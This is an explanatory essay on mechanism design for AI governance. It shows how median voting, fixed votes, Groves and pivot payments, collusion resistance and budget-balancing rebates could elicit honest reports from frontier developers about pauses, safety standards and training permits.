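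The median also beats every other length in a majority vote. The developers that want 3, 6 and 12 months prefer 3 months to 1, and those that want 0, 1 and 3 months prefer 3 months to 6. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing both properties in 1948.

The average has neither property. Honest reports give an average of 4.4 months, but the developer that wants 12 can get 12 by reporting 50. Capping reports at 12 months doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. If the others are honest, the developer that wants 6 can raise the average to 5.6 by reporting 12, and the developer that wants 3 can lower it to 3.8 by reporting 0. Picking one developer at random and using its report would also give 4.4 months on average if reports are honest, but with a one-in-five chance of no pause.

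### Adding fixed votes

If a regulator thinks the developers' median pause is too short, it can lengthen the pause by adding its own votes. Honest reporting remains each developer's best strategy as long as the regulator fixes those votes before anyone reports. A fixed vote affects the median in the same way as a rival's report, and under the median rule honesty is best whatever the rivals report.

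The table shows the result for the same five developers when the longest pause allowed is 12 months.

| Fixed votes (months) | Pause chosen (months) | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | The ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The shortest pause any developer wants |
| 0, 12, 12, 12 | 6 | The second-longest |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | The longest |
| 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 | 4.8 | A compromise close to the average |

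Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that if developers report only their favorite pause and the rule treats them all alike, every strategy-proof and efficient rule picks the median of their reports and a set of fixed votes, with fewer fixed votes than developers. "Efficient" here means that no other pause would be better for one developer without being worse for another, which is a weaker condition than maximizing total value.

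With one more fixed vote than there are developers, the regulator can also set a minimum pause. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows this in its account of Moulin's theorem. In the example, three fixed votes for 2 months and three for 12 months leave the result at 3 months. But if all five developers asked for no pause, they would get 2 months. Every developer would then prefer a shorter pause, but a regulator that also has to consider the public may accept that.

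The best placement of the fixed votes depends on what the regulator expects developers to want. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) derives the placement that gives the highest expected total value when developers' payoffs are linear in their types. If types are independent and uniformly distributed, the number of fixed votes for an option should be proportional to the share of types that like it best. A regulator with mistaken expectations will choose worse pauses, but developers will still have no reason to lie. The result comes close to the ideal when there are many voters, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

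### A long pause or none

Some developers may not have single-peaked preferences. Suppose one believes a safety problem takes a year of research to solve. A 12-month pause would be worth the lost sales, but a pause of 3 or 6 months would lose sales and leave the problem unsolved. This developer likes 12 months best and no pause next, and it prefers 1 month to 3. Economists call preferences with the worst option in the middle *single-dipped*.

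If the other four want 0, 1, 3 and 6 months and the developer honestly reports 12, the median gives a 3-month pause. If it reports 0 instead, the median falls to 1 month, which it prefers to 3. It therefore does better to vote for no pause, even though it wants the longest pause of the five. If the other four wanted 0, 1, 12 and 12 months, it would do better to report 12 honestly, so it has no dominant strategy.

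The regulator could reject any ranking that isn't single-peaked, but as Conitzer and Walsh point out, that forces voters who hold such rankings to misreport. It could instead hold a yes-or-no vote on a 12-month pause, which makes honest voting a dominant strategy again but rules out any shorter pause.

Some departures from single-peakedness leave the rule strategy-proof. For example, if the fixed votes guarantee a pause of at least 2 months, it doesn't matter how a developer ranks shorter pauses. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, characterize the largest sets of preferences for which rules of this kind remain strategy-proof, and find that these sets depend on how the rule distributes power among the participants.

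### Rules with several parts

A pause has one dimension, but the quotas proposed by AI Futures Project have two, and a full agreement might have a dozen. The natural extension is to take the median of the developers' preferred settings on each dimension separately. This works if each developer's preferred setting on one dimension does not depend on the settings of the others.

A developer's best vote often depends on how its rivals vote. Suppose three developers vote on the length of a pause and on the share of computing power reserved for safety research, and the median vote on each is adopted. Developer 3 would ideally have a 3-month pause and a 25 percent share, but without a pause it would want a 40 percent share to make up for the lost time. Its rivals both vote for no pause, and they vote for shares of 10 and 40 percent. If Developer 3 votes for its ideal, the result is no pause and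 a 25 percent share. If it votes for 40 percent instead, it gets the share it prefers when there is no pause. If its rivals had voted for a 3-month pause, voting for 25 percent would have been better.

No other method of combining the votes avoids this problem. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved that when a decision has more than one dimension, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, even if all preferences are continuous and convex. Preferences are convex if a compromise between two packages is never worse than both of them. This excludes a developer that would accept a long pause or no pause but likes a short one least, so the result does not depend on such cases. It does require that developers could hold any continuous and convex preferences, including ones where a developer's preferred choice on one part of the decision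 depends on what is chosen for another.

Zhou's theorem is a version of Gibbard-Satterthwaite for public goods, which everyone shares, like a common safety rule. Developers also care about goods they don't share, such as their own allowance of chips or an exemption for one of their products. Moreno and Moscoso (2011), in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods*, show that using these private goods in place of money doesn't generally get around the theorem. If developers may have any continuous preferences under which more of their own goods is never worse, a strategy-proof mechanism that can produce three or more different common rules is dictatorial. If preferences must also be convex, the same holds when the possible common rules vary in at least two dimensions.

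Even developers who agree that more safety is better can still be in conflict. Suppose they share a fixed budget for research on security, monitoring and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). All want more of each but disagree about how to divide the money. *A Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies* proves a dictatorship result for settings like this, where preferences are continuous, increasing and concave and only the feasible set limits what participants can have.

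The regulator can avoid this problem by offering only packages that lie along a line. For instance, each additional month of pause could come with another 4 percentage points of computing power for safety research, from no pause and no quota up to 12 months and 48 percent. Convex preferences are single-peaked along such a line (ignoring ties), so choosing the median of the developers' reported favorites again makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. The drawback is that developers can't have a long pause with a small research quota, even if they all prefer it.

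A limit on risk would also reduce the decision to one number. AI Futures Project suggests that the government might require each company to keep existential risk below 1 percent a month, as estimated by outside assessors. The government would set the limit in this proposal, but developers could in principle set it by median vote. They would still have to trust the assessors' estimates, and AI Futures Project considers a risk limit harder to implement than quotas or an age limit.

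### Harm to the public and strength of preference

The ordinary median takes into account only the developers' preferences. Suppose each developer loses $10 million for every month the pause is shorter or longer than that developer's ideal, and the public loses $40 million for every month the pause is shorter than 12 months. A 3-month pause then costs developers $170 million and the public $360 million, for a total of $530 million. A 12-month pause costs developers $380 million and the public nothing.

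Fixed votes can correct this. The median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total distance from them, and in this example the public's loss per month is four times a developer's. Four fixed votes for 12 months therefore give the public the right weight, so the median of all the votes minimizes the total loss whatever lengths the developers prefer. But the regulator has to know the size of the harm in advance, as it does when it charges developers for expected harm.

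The correction also relies on every developer losing the same amount per month. Leaving the public aside, the developer that wants 12 months might lose $100 million for each month the pause differs from its preferred length, while the others still lose $10 million. The median of 3 months would then cost the five developers $980 million in total, compared with $380 million for a 12-month pause. If the regulator gave more weight to developers that reported larger losses, all of them would have reason to exaggerate their losses.

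Gershkov and colleagues prove that in their model no efficient dominant-strategy rule without payments can take account of how strongly participants feel, or even of how they rank the options below their favorite. To let strength of preference count while keeping honesty dominant, the regulator would have to penalize claims of strong preference. It can do this with payments if developers value money additively, as u = v(d, θ) + t assumes.

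## Using payments to get honest reports

Payments let a regulator consider how much each developer stands to gain or lose, which the median rule ignores. They remove the incentive to exaggerate by making each developer pay an amount equal to the loss its report causes the others.

Payments can get honest reports this way only if an extra dollar is worth the same to a developer under every decision, as the formula u = v(d, θ) + t implies. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls this assumption fairly reasonable in many circumstances. It suits a company weighing a safety cost against a tax, but may not suit a state that would accept no sum of money for losing a military lead.

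### A safety standard for three developers

Suppose a regulator is considering a joint standard for protecting model weights from theft. The standard is worth $60 million to Developer A, but it would cost Developer B $30 million and Developer C $10 million. The net benefit is $20 million, so adopting the standard is efficient. The regulator doesn't know these numbers and has to ask the developers for them.

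If the regulator charged nothing and adopted the standard whenever the reports added up to more than zero, B could block it by reporting −1,000. Charging each developer the gain it reports would not work either. A would want to report the smallest gain that would still get the standard adopted. That amount depends on what B and C report (it is just over 40 if they are honest), so A would have no dominant strategy.

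The solution is to base a developer's payment on what the others report. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, introduced payments of this kind for a conglomerate whose head needs accurate information from the managers of its semi-autonomous units. Under a *Groves payment*, the transfer to a developer is

t = R(d) + h,

where R(d) is the total value that the other developers report for the chosen decision, and h is any amount that the developer's own report can't affect.

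Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for the developer. The regulator chooses the decision that maximizes r(d) + R(d), where r(d) is the value the developer reports. The developer's payoff is v(d) + R(d) + h, where v(d) is its true value. If it reports honestly, r equals v, so the regulator maximizes v(d) + R(d). Since h is fixed, this also maximizes the developer's payoff. A false report therefore cannot make the developer better off, whether or not the others' reports are true.

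If h is zero, A pays $40 million, B receives $50 million and C receives $30 million. Each developer ends up with $20 million, which is their combined gain, so each wants exactly what the regulator wants. But the regulator has to cover the $40 million difference between what it pays out and what it collects.

The economist Edward Clarke proposed a different h that avoids paying the developers. The regulator calculates the best total the others could have had by deciding without the developer, and sets h to minus that amount. Under this *pivot payment*, a developer pays only if its report changes the decision, and the payment equals the loss that change causes the others. The table shows the result in millions of dollars.

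| Developer | Value of the standard | Total for the other two | Decision without this developer | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +60 | −40 | Reject | 40 | +20 |
| B | −30 | +50 | Adopt | 0 | −30 |
| C | −10 | +30 | Adopt | 0 | −10 |

A is *pivotal* because B and C alone would reject the standard. It pays their combined loss of 40 and keeps a gain of 20. Any report above 40 would give A the same result, but with a report below 40, the standard would be rejected and A would lose that gain. If the standard were worth only 35 to A, A could still get it adopted by reporting 60, but would pay 40 for it. B could block the standard by reporting a loss of more than 50, but would pay 50 to avoid a loss of 30. To block it, C would have to pay 30 to avoid a loss of 10.

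The regulator still has to decide what to do with A's $40 million, and B and C would stay out of the scheme if they could.

The regulator can also count the public's benefit by adding a fixed number to the total. If the standard would save the public an expected $30 million in harm, A would pay only $10 million, because the public's gain offsets most of the loss to B and C. If it would save the public more than $40 million, the standard would pass without A's support and nobody would pay. Nisan treats the cost of a public project similarly, by adding the government as a player whose value everyone knows.

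Pivot payments also work for allocating something scarce. Suppose the regulator allows only two large training runs a year, and four developers value a permit at 90, 70, 50 and 20. The two highest bidders get the permits and each pays 50, because each keeps a permit from the developer that values one at 50. A developer's bid determines whether it gets a permit but not what it pays. With a single permit, this is the second-price auction that the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961.

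### Charging for harm when costs are private

A simple charge for expected harm breaks down when one developer's carelessness weakens another's precautions, because the right charge then depends on every developer's private costs. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, showed how to solve this problem for firms that privately know what it costs them to pollute less. For AI developers with private safety costs, the scheme would have four steps:

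1. The regulator announces how it will calculate taxes from reports and conduct.
2. Each developer reports what every level of safety would cost it.
3. The regulator finds the combination of safety levels with the lowest total of harm and reported costs, and assigns each developer its level.
4. Each developer chooses its actual level, which the regulator observes, and pays the tax.

The tax is

T = D(x, y) + K + h.

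Here x is the developer's actual safety level, y stands for the levels the regulator assigned to the other developers, and D(x, y) is the resulting harm. K is what the others say their assigned levels will cost them, and h depends only on their reports.

Apart from h, a developer's tax plus its own safety cost equals the total cost to society. The regulator assigns safety levels that minimize this total for the reported costs. A developer therefore pays least by reporting honestly and meeting its assigned level, whatever its rivals report. The tax depends on the levels the regulator assigned to rivals, not the levels they choose, so a rival that disobeys doesn't change the developer's best choice.

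Suppose being careful costs Developer 1 $25 million. Harm is $10 million if both developers are careful, $70 million if only one is, and $90 million if neither is. The table shows the total cost to society, in millions of dollars, for two possible values of Developer 2's cost of being careful.

| | Harm | Total if care costs Developer 2 $30 million | Total if care costs Developer 2 $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|
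| Both careful | 10 | 65 | 105 |
| Only Developer 1 careful | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Only Developer 2 careful | 70 | 100 | 140 |
| Neither careful | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In the first case, the efficient outcome is for both developers to be careful. In the second, the efficient outcome is for neither to be careful, because Developer 1's care would cost 25 and on its own would prevent only 20 of harm. The regulator therefore needs to know Developer 2's cost to decide whether to ask Developer 1 to be careful.

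Suppose Developer 2 reports a cost of 30 and the regulator sets h to −30. If Developer 1 is honest, its tax is 10 if it is careful and 70 if it is careless, so it chooses to be careful, for a total cost of 35. If it instead claims that care would cost it 70, the regulator asks neither developer to be careful. Developer 1's tax is then 40 if it is careful and 60 if it is careless, and its lowest possible total cost is 60, which is 25 more than if it had been honest.

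The dominant strategy under this scheme is to report honestly and do what the regulator asks. Because the regulator may ask for nothing, being careful is not itself a dominant strategy.

Dasgupta and colleagues compare their scheme with a 1977 proposal by Kwerel, in which the regulator issues tradable pollution licences and subsidizes firms that hold more than they need. Under Kwerel's scheme, a firm does best by being honest only if it expects the others to be honest. The scheme also relies on a competitive market for licences, which a handful of AI developers could hardly provide.

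The regulator could instead base taxes on the probable distribution of costs, without asking for reports. Dasgupta and colleagues find that this works nearly as well when there are many firms, their costs come from the same distribution and harm depends only on total pollution, because the actual mix of costs will then be close to the expected one. With only a few developers, one developer's unusual costs can change what all of them should do, so honest reports are more useful.

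Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the regulator already knows the harm from every combination of pollution levels and can monitor those levels at no cost. An AI regulator would need to know the expected harm from every combination of safety levels, including combinations that nobody has tried. Developers may have the best evidence about that harm, but under the scheme they report only their costs.

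The scheme also assumes that a developer's safety cost doesn't depend on its rivals' conduct. In a race it does, because a developer loses more by being cautious when a rival is moving fast. The regulator could ask developers to report how much they value each combination of safety levels across all developers, but it would then have to enforce the levels it assigned. Otherwise, each developer's best choice would again depend on whether its rivals complied.

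### No other payments will do

Groves payments have drawbacks, but a regulator who wants a mechanism that always reaches an efficient decision and gives everyone a dominant strategy has no alternative. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that any mechanism with both properties is equivalent to one with Groves payments, so the regulator can choose only h.

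In the three-developer example, only a price of exactly 40 removes every incentive for A to lie about the standard's value. If the regulator charged A 45 and the standard were worth 42 to A, adopting it would be efficient, but A would understate its value to avoid paying 45. If the regulator charged 35 and the standard were worth 37 to A, adopting it would be inefficient, but A would overstate its value to get it adopted.

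This argument works only if A's value might be close to 40. If the regulator knew that the standard was worth either 20 or 60 to A, any price between 20 and 60 would keep A honest. Laffont and Green's proof relied on a very large set of possible valuations, so it left open whether a regulator who could rule some of them out would have more freedom.

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the regulator usually would not. His result holds if the set of possible valuations is *smoothly connected*, meaning that any valuation in the set can change gradually into any other, without jumps or kinks, while staying in the set. Every convex set meets this condition. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two valuations in it. The set of all continuous valuations is convex, and so is the much smaller set of concave quadratic ones. A set with only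 the values 20 and 60 is not smoothly connected, because it contains no values between them.

Holmström also constructed a case in which kinks in one participant's valuations are enough to let other payments work. But he regarded his theorem as a negative result, because it means that restricting the possible valuations will not usually remove the drawbacks of Groves payments. Safety costs can take almost any value within a range, so the exceptions will probably be of little help to an AI regulator.

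### Which decisions payments can support

These theorems apply to efficient decisions, but a regulator may have another goal. It might, for example, want the option that leaves the worst-off developer as well off as possible, so that no company suffers a severe loss. Payments can't always make honesty a dominant strategy under such a rule.

Suppose the options are no standard, which is worth zero to everyone, a weak standard and a strong one. Developer 2 values the weak standard at 10 and the strong one at 1. The regulator's choice depends on Developer 1's values:

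| Developer 1's value for the weak standard | Developer 1's value for the strong standard | Worst result under the weak standard | Worst result under the strong standard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 1 | Weak |
| −5 | 9 | −5 | 1 | Strong |

If Developer 1 values the weak standard at 5 and the strong standard at 20, it prefers the strong one by 15 but gets the weak one. It could get the strong one by claiming values of −5 and 9, and to prevent this the regulator has to charge it at least 15 more under the strong standard than under the weak one. But if its values really are −5 and 9, it prefers the strong standard by only 14, so with that price difference it would claim 5 and 20 to get the weak one, and therefore no payments can prevent both lies.

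The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how general this problem is. Suppose at least three outcomes are possible and developers may attach any values to them. A strategy-proof mechanism with payments must then choose the decision that maximizes

w₁v₁(d) + w₂v₂(d) + … + c(d),

where the weights w and the bonus c(d) for each decision are fixed in advance. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, describe the resulting mechanisms as weighted variants of the Groves scheme.

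Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call Roberts' theorem a counterpart to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money. With payments, the regulator no longer has to let one developer's preferences decide the outcome, but the regulator can take every developer into account only by adding up their values with fixed weights.

The bonus c(d) lets the regulator favor safety. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) suggests that it can represent societal values that individual preferences leave out, such as externalities or the welfare of future generations. For example, if a weak standard is worth 25 to the developers in total and a strong one 20, bonuses of 10 and 20 raise the totals to 35 and 40, so the regulator chooses the strong one. The bonuses can be as large as the regulator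 likes, but they can't depend on what developers report.

Carbajal and colleagues also correct a detail of the theorem. If some developers have zero weight, maximizing the weighted total does not guarantee strategy-proofness, because the regulator might break ties in a way that rewards those developers for lying.

A regulator has more freedom when there are only two outcomes. It could adopt a standard with a positive total unless some developer would lose more than $25 million. B's loss of $30 million would then block the standard in the three-developer example. To keep B from exaggerating a smaller loss, the regulator could charge it $25 million for blocking a standard that would otherwise pass. Such rules can be strategy-proof as long as a developer never turns adoption into rejection by raising its reported value. *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* shows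 that if valuations are unbounded and the rule must also satisfy an independence condition, it must again follow Roberts's formula.

Limits on how much developers can gain or lose can also allow strategy-proof rules outside Roberts's family. Mishra and Sen give an example with two participants, three options and all values between 0 and 1. But they prove that a regulator who treats all options alike must still use a weighted total when each participant's values for every option can lie anywhere in the same open interval.

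Restricting the shape of preferences can also help. When a decision lies along one dimension, such as the length of a pause, and valuations are strictly concave, Laffont and Maskin characterize a wider family of strategy-proof rules, including the median rule, which needs no payments.

### Developers that collude

Groves payments make honesty dominant for a developer acting alone, but developers may coordinate their reports. Suppose B and C each report −100 in the three-developer example. The reported total is −140, so the regulator rejects the standard. Neither B nor C pays anything, because removing just one of their reports would still leave the total negative. B avoids a loss of 30 and C avoids a loss of 10, while A loses its net gain of 20.

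B and C don't need an enforceable contract to do this. If B expects C to report −100, B knows that the standard will fail and can report −100 at no cost. The same is true for C. Their false reports therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though honesty is a dominant strategy for both. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives a similar example of an inefficient equilibrium in a second-price auction.

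Some mechanisms make collusion harder to sustain. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) describes a mechanism for dividing a budget. Under certain assumptions, at least one member of any colluding group would do better by breaking the agreement. By contrast, in the three-developer example, neither B nor C would gain by breaking theirs.

Green and Laffont point out in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that colluders do take a risk, because they may misjudge what the others will report. If the standard were worth 150 to A, reports of −100 from B and C would still block it, but B and C would each have to pay 50. They could make such a payment less likely by each reporting −1,000, since they would then pay only if A reported more than 1,000. Capping reported losses at 50 would reduce the gain from collusion without eliminating it. If the standard were again worth 60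 to A, B would pay 10 to avoid a loss of 30, and C would break even.

No choice of h solves the problem. Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no efficient mechanism makes honesty dominant for every coalition as well as for every individual. They credit Bennett and Conn with proving this independently. Green and Laffont also showed that honesty can't be made dominant for both individuals and coalitions of even a single size, such as pairs.

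The regulator can avoid the problem if it knows who is colluding with whom, by treating each coalition as a single developer. If B and C had to report jointly, blocking the standard would cost them 60 and save them only 40.

Giving up efficiency doesn't generally prevent collusion. For example, developers can use side payments to manipulate the median rule. In the earlier case, five developers have ideal pauses of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and each loses $10 million for every month the actual pause differs from its ideal. If the developer that wants 3 months reported 6, the median would rise to 6. That developer would lose $30 million, but the two that want longer pauses would gain $30 million each and could cover its loss. Laffont and Maskin prove more generally that, for decisions along one dimension, no sufficiently smooth strategy-proof rule that responds to reports can withstand coalitions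 whose members can compensate each other.

Collusion matters less when there are many participants. Green and Laffont show that as a population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any small coalition could gain more than a trivial amount per member under the pivot payment. But this result only covers coalitions with fewer members than the sixth root of the population. Even a pair is too large when there are 64 or fewer participants, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

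Green and Laffont also argue that large coalitions would struggle to enforce their agreements and would be easy for outsiders to infiltrate. A few developers whose executives know each other would have less trouble with both, although antitrust law might deter them from colluding.

Collusion can also lower the price in an auction. In the permit auction, the developer that values a permit at 50 could agree to bid nothing, which would cut the price for both winners from 50 to 20. The developer that values a permit at 70 would save 30 and could share the savings with the developer that bid nothing. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) proves that collusion in auctions of this kind never raises total welfare or revenue and never wins the colluders more items. It also shows that adding one honest bidder for every colluder brings expected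 welfare back to at least the efficient level for the original bidders, if all values are drawn independently from the same distribution. This remedy would be hard to apply to permits because a regulator can't easily increase the number of frontier developers.

Kudva and colleagues propose using machine learning to predict which bidders are colluding, and setting the price from the other bids. If the predictions are correct, honesty is a dominant strategy even for the colluding bidders. Wrongly flagging an honest bidder does more damage than missing a colluder. This approach is most practical when auctions are frequent and the auctioneer has plenty of data about the bidders, conditions that would be hard to meet in an industry with so few companies.

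Csóka describes a mechanism that resists collusion, but in which honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. The regulator processes the reports one at a time. If a report raises another developer's expected payoff, that developer pays the reporting developer the amount of the gain. If it lowers the payoff, the reporting developer compensates the other for the loss. An honest developer is then guaranteed a certain average payoff across its possible types, whatever the others do. In Csóka's example, three participants are each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6 from a project. Honesty guarantees each an average of 3, and the three together can expect at most 9, so two colluders can't expect more than 6 between them if the third is honest. But to calculate the payments, the regulator has to know how likely each type is, and the types have to be independent. Rival developers that use similar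 methods and hire from the same pool of researchers may well have related costs, which would violate the independence condition.

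## Balancing the budget

Pivot payments lead the three developers to the right decision about the security standard, but A pays $40 million for a standard worth $20 million to the group in total. If that money leaves the group, the developers are together $20 million worse off than if nobody had proposed a standard.

The regulator could use A's payment to compensate B and C for the losses they report. With honest reports, B would get $30 million and C $10 million, nobody would be worse off, and no money would be left over. But B could instead claim a loss of $45 million. The standard would still pass, because the reports would add up to $5 million. A would pay $55 million, and B would collect $45 million of it, making $15 million by lying. The standard fails if B and C together claim too much, so B's best claim depends on C's, and B has no dominant strategy.

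Dividing the payment equally has the same flaw. A's payment of 40 gives each developer 13.3, but B could raise each share, including its own, to 18.3 by claiming 45. Pivot payments give B no reason to misreport, because B gets none of the money its report makes A pay.

### Why the money cannot stay in the group

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, in general, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy while also always reaching an efficient decision and balancing the budget. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits them with the first proof.

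The reason follows from the form of Groves payments, which Holmström showed to be the only ones that achieve the first two goals for most realistic sets of valuations. Let S be the total value of the efficient decision. Each developer's transfer is the value of that decision to the others, plus an amount h that its own report can't affect. Adding up the transfers of n developers counts everyone's value n − 1 times:

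total transfers = (n − 1)S + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

Here h₁ can depend on every type except Developer 1's, h₂ on every type except Developer 2's, and so on. If the total is always zero, S must equal −(h₁ + … + hₙ)/(n − 1). The budget can therefore always balance only if S can be written as g₁ + … + gₙ, where each gᵢ does not depend on Developer i's type. If S has this form, the regulator can always balance the budget by setting each hᵢ to −(n − 1)gᵢ.

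To see that the security standard fails this test, suppose each developer's value can lie anywhere in a range, and take two values from each: 60 and 35 for A, −30 and 0 for B, and −10 and 0 for C. The table lists all eight combinations. A row's sign is plus if an even number of its values differ from those in the first row, and minus otherwise.

| A | B | C | Sum of values | S | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
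| 60 | −30 | −10 | 20 | 20 | + |
| 35 | −30 | −10 | −5 | 0 | − |
| 60 | 0 | −10 | 50 | 50 | − |
| 60 | −30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | − |
| 35 | 0 | −10 | 25 | 25 | + |
| 35 | −30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | + |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | + |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 | − |

A term that leaves out A's value is the same in any two rows that differ only in A's value. Those rows have opposite signs, so the term cancels in the signed sum. Terms that leave out B's or C's value cancel in the same way. If S could be split into such terms, the signed sum of S would be zero, but it is −5.

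The second row causes the imbalance because it is the only case in which the regulator rejects the standard, which makes S 0 instead of −5. The transfers include S twice, so their signed sum across the eight cases is −10 whatever h the regulator chooses. The budget is therefore out of balance by at least $1.25 million in at least one of those cases.

For decisions that vary smoothly, Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, derive a condition equivalent to

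∂ⁿS / ∂θ₁∂θ₂…∂θₙ = 0

for all types. If this derivative is nonzero anywhere, the developers' types interact in a way that no sum of such terms can reproduce.

The condition usually fails. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism* (Walker, 1980) showed that in a broad class of problems with money, every strategy-proof mechanism gives wasteful outcomes "virtually everywhere". *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extended this to any economy whose participants can't be separated into groups with no potential conflicts of interest between them. AI developers in a race can't be separated in this way.

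Hurwicz and Walker proved that a continuous mechanism in such an economy fails on an *open dense* set of preferences. This means that failures occur arbitrarily close to every combination of preferences, and that each failure persists if preferences change slightly. But an open dense set can have a low probability, and the theorem does not quantify the waste. A regulator can therefore still hope to keep the waste small.

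### An exception for three or more developers

The budget can balance if developers' valuations have a particular quadratic form. Suppose developer i values safety level x at

θᵢx − x²/2.

Its favorite level is θᵢ, and its loss at any other level is half the square of the distance from θᵢ. With n developers whose types add up to T, the total value is Tx − nx²/2. This is largest when x = T/n, the average of their favorite levels, so

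S = T²/(2n).

Expanding T² gives only squares such as θ₁² and products of two types such as θ₁θ₂. With three or more developers, each term leaves out at least one developer's type, so S splits as required. With two developers, S is (θ₁ + θ₂)²/4, which contains θ₁θ₂/2. That term involves both types, so the mixed derivative is ½ instead of zero and the budget can't balance.

With three developers, one set of balanced payments gives a developer of type a, whose rivals have types b and c, a transfer of

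[(b − c)²/2 − (a − b)(a − c)] / 9.

Suppose x is the length of a pause, and three developers prefer 3, 6 and 12 months. The regulator chooses the average, 7 months. In millions of dollars, the first developer pays 1, the second receives 6.5 and the third pays 5.5. The third also loses 12.5 because the pause is 5 months shorter than it prefers, so its total loss is 18. If it reported 15 months instead, the pause would be 8 months and its loss from the pause's length would fall to 8, but it would pay 11.5, for a total loss of 19.5. With these payments, honesty is a dominant strategy even though the regulator chooses the average.

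The formula also suggests why a third developer helps. Its first term pays each developer according to how much the other two disagree, so each is the outside party to a dispute between its rivals. With only two developers, there is no outside party. Laffont and Maskin prove that two participants can't balance the budget with any smooth valuations under which each report always affects the decision, assuming also that the total valuation is curved at the chosen level. A treaty between two states would have this problem.

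The quadratic form allows some developers to lose more than others when x is a given distance from their favorite level. Suppose developer i's value is θᵢx − cᵢx²/2. S is then T²/(2C), where C is the sum of the c's. S still splits if the regulator knows the c's, but not if they are private, because C then depends on every developer's type. In practice, how strongly each developer feels is one of the main things the regulator wants to learn.

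Other plausible valuations also fail to allow a balanced budget. Suppose safety has diminishing returns and a constant cost per unit, so that developer i's value is θᵢ log x − x. For three developers, S is T log(T/3) − T, and its mixed derivative is −1/T², which is never zero. Laffont and Maskin list several such failures and conjecture that the quadratic case is the only nontrivial one that allows balance. That exception doesn't cover a yes-or-no standard or a safety level at which a developer would have to abandon a product.

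The exception is more useful as an approximation. If three developers have smooth valuations and the regulator knows each developer's type to within a narrow range, it can choose payments that nearly balance the budget. Halving all three ranges cuts the bound on the imbalance to about an eighth, because the imbalance comes only from differences in all three types at once.

### Letting an outside party keep the money

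A regulator that can't balance the budget among developers can give the surplus to someone else. If A's $40 million goes to a national treasury, the developers together lose $20 million and the treasury gains $40 million, so the overall gain is still $20 million.

Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, uses this approach for pollution licenses. He points out that the impossibility theorem assumes that every participant's type is unknown. A regulator whose objective is known can keep a surplus or cover a deficit without affecting anyone's incentives.

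Giving the surplus to an outside recipient works only if the developers don't care what happens to the money. Suppose the surplus goes to a safety research fund and developer B values each dollar in the fund at 10 cents. By claiming a loss of $45 million instead of $30 million, B adds $15 million to the fund at developer A's expense and gains $1.5 million. The recipient also shouldn't influence the decision, because it collects money only when some developer is pivotal and so profits from disagreement.

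A national regulator can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a treaty body may not have a suitable outsider. Cavallo suggests in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* that a group without a central authority could publicly destroy the surplus. Rival companies or states seem unlikely to agree to that when the sums are large.

### Rebates that ignore one's own report

The regulator can return part of the surplus without affecting incentives if each developer's rebate depends only on the others' reports. Under Cavallo's rule, the regulator holds the others' reports fixed, finds the smallest surplus that any report from the developer could produce, and gives the developer 1/n of it. Each rebate is therefore at most 1/n of the actual surplus, so the rebates can never total more than the money collected.

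Suppose the regulator auctions one training permit to four developers that value it at 90, 70, 50 and 20. The highest bidder wins and pays 70. For each developer, the smallest possible revenue given the other three bids is the second-highest of those bids, which is the price if that developer bids nothing.

| Value of the permit | Second-highest bid among the others | Rebate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
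| 90 | 50 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| 70 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 70 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 70 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The rebates return 60 of the 70, and no developer can raise its own rebate by changing its bid. The remaining 10 has to leave the group.

In *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, Moulin (2007) found the rebates that do best in the worst case. With four bidders, each receives two-sevenths of the second-highest bid among the others minus one-seventh of the third-highest. These rebates return only 52.9 in the example, but they do better than Cavallo's rule in the worst case. The table shows the largest share of the winner's value that can leave the group.

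| Number of bidders | Cavallo's rebates | Moulin's rebates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
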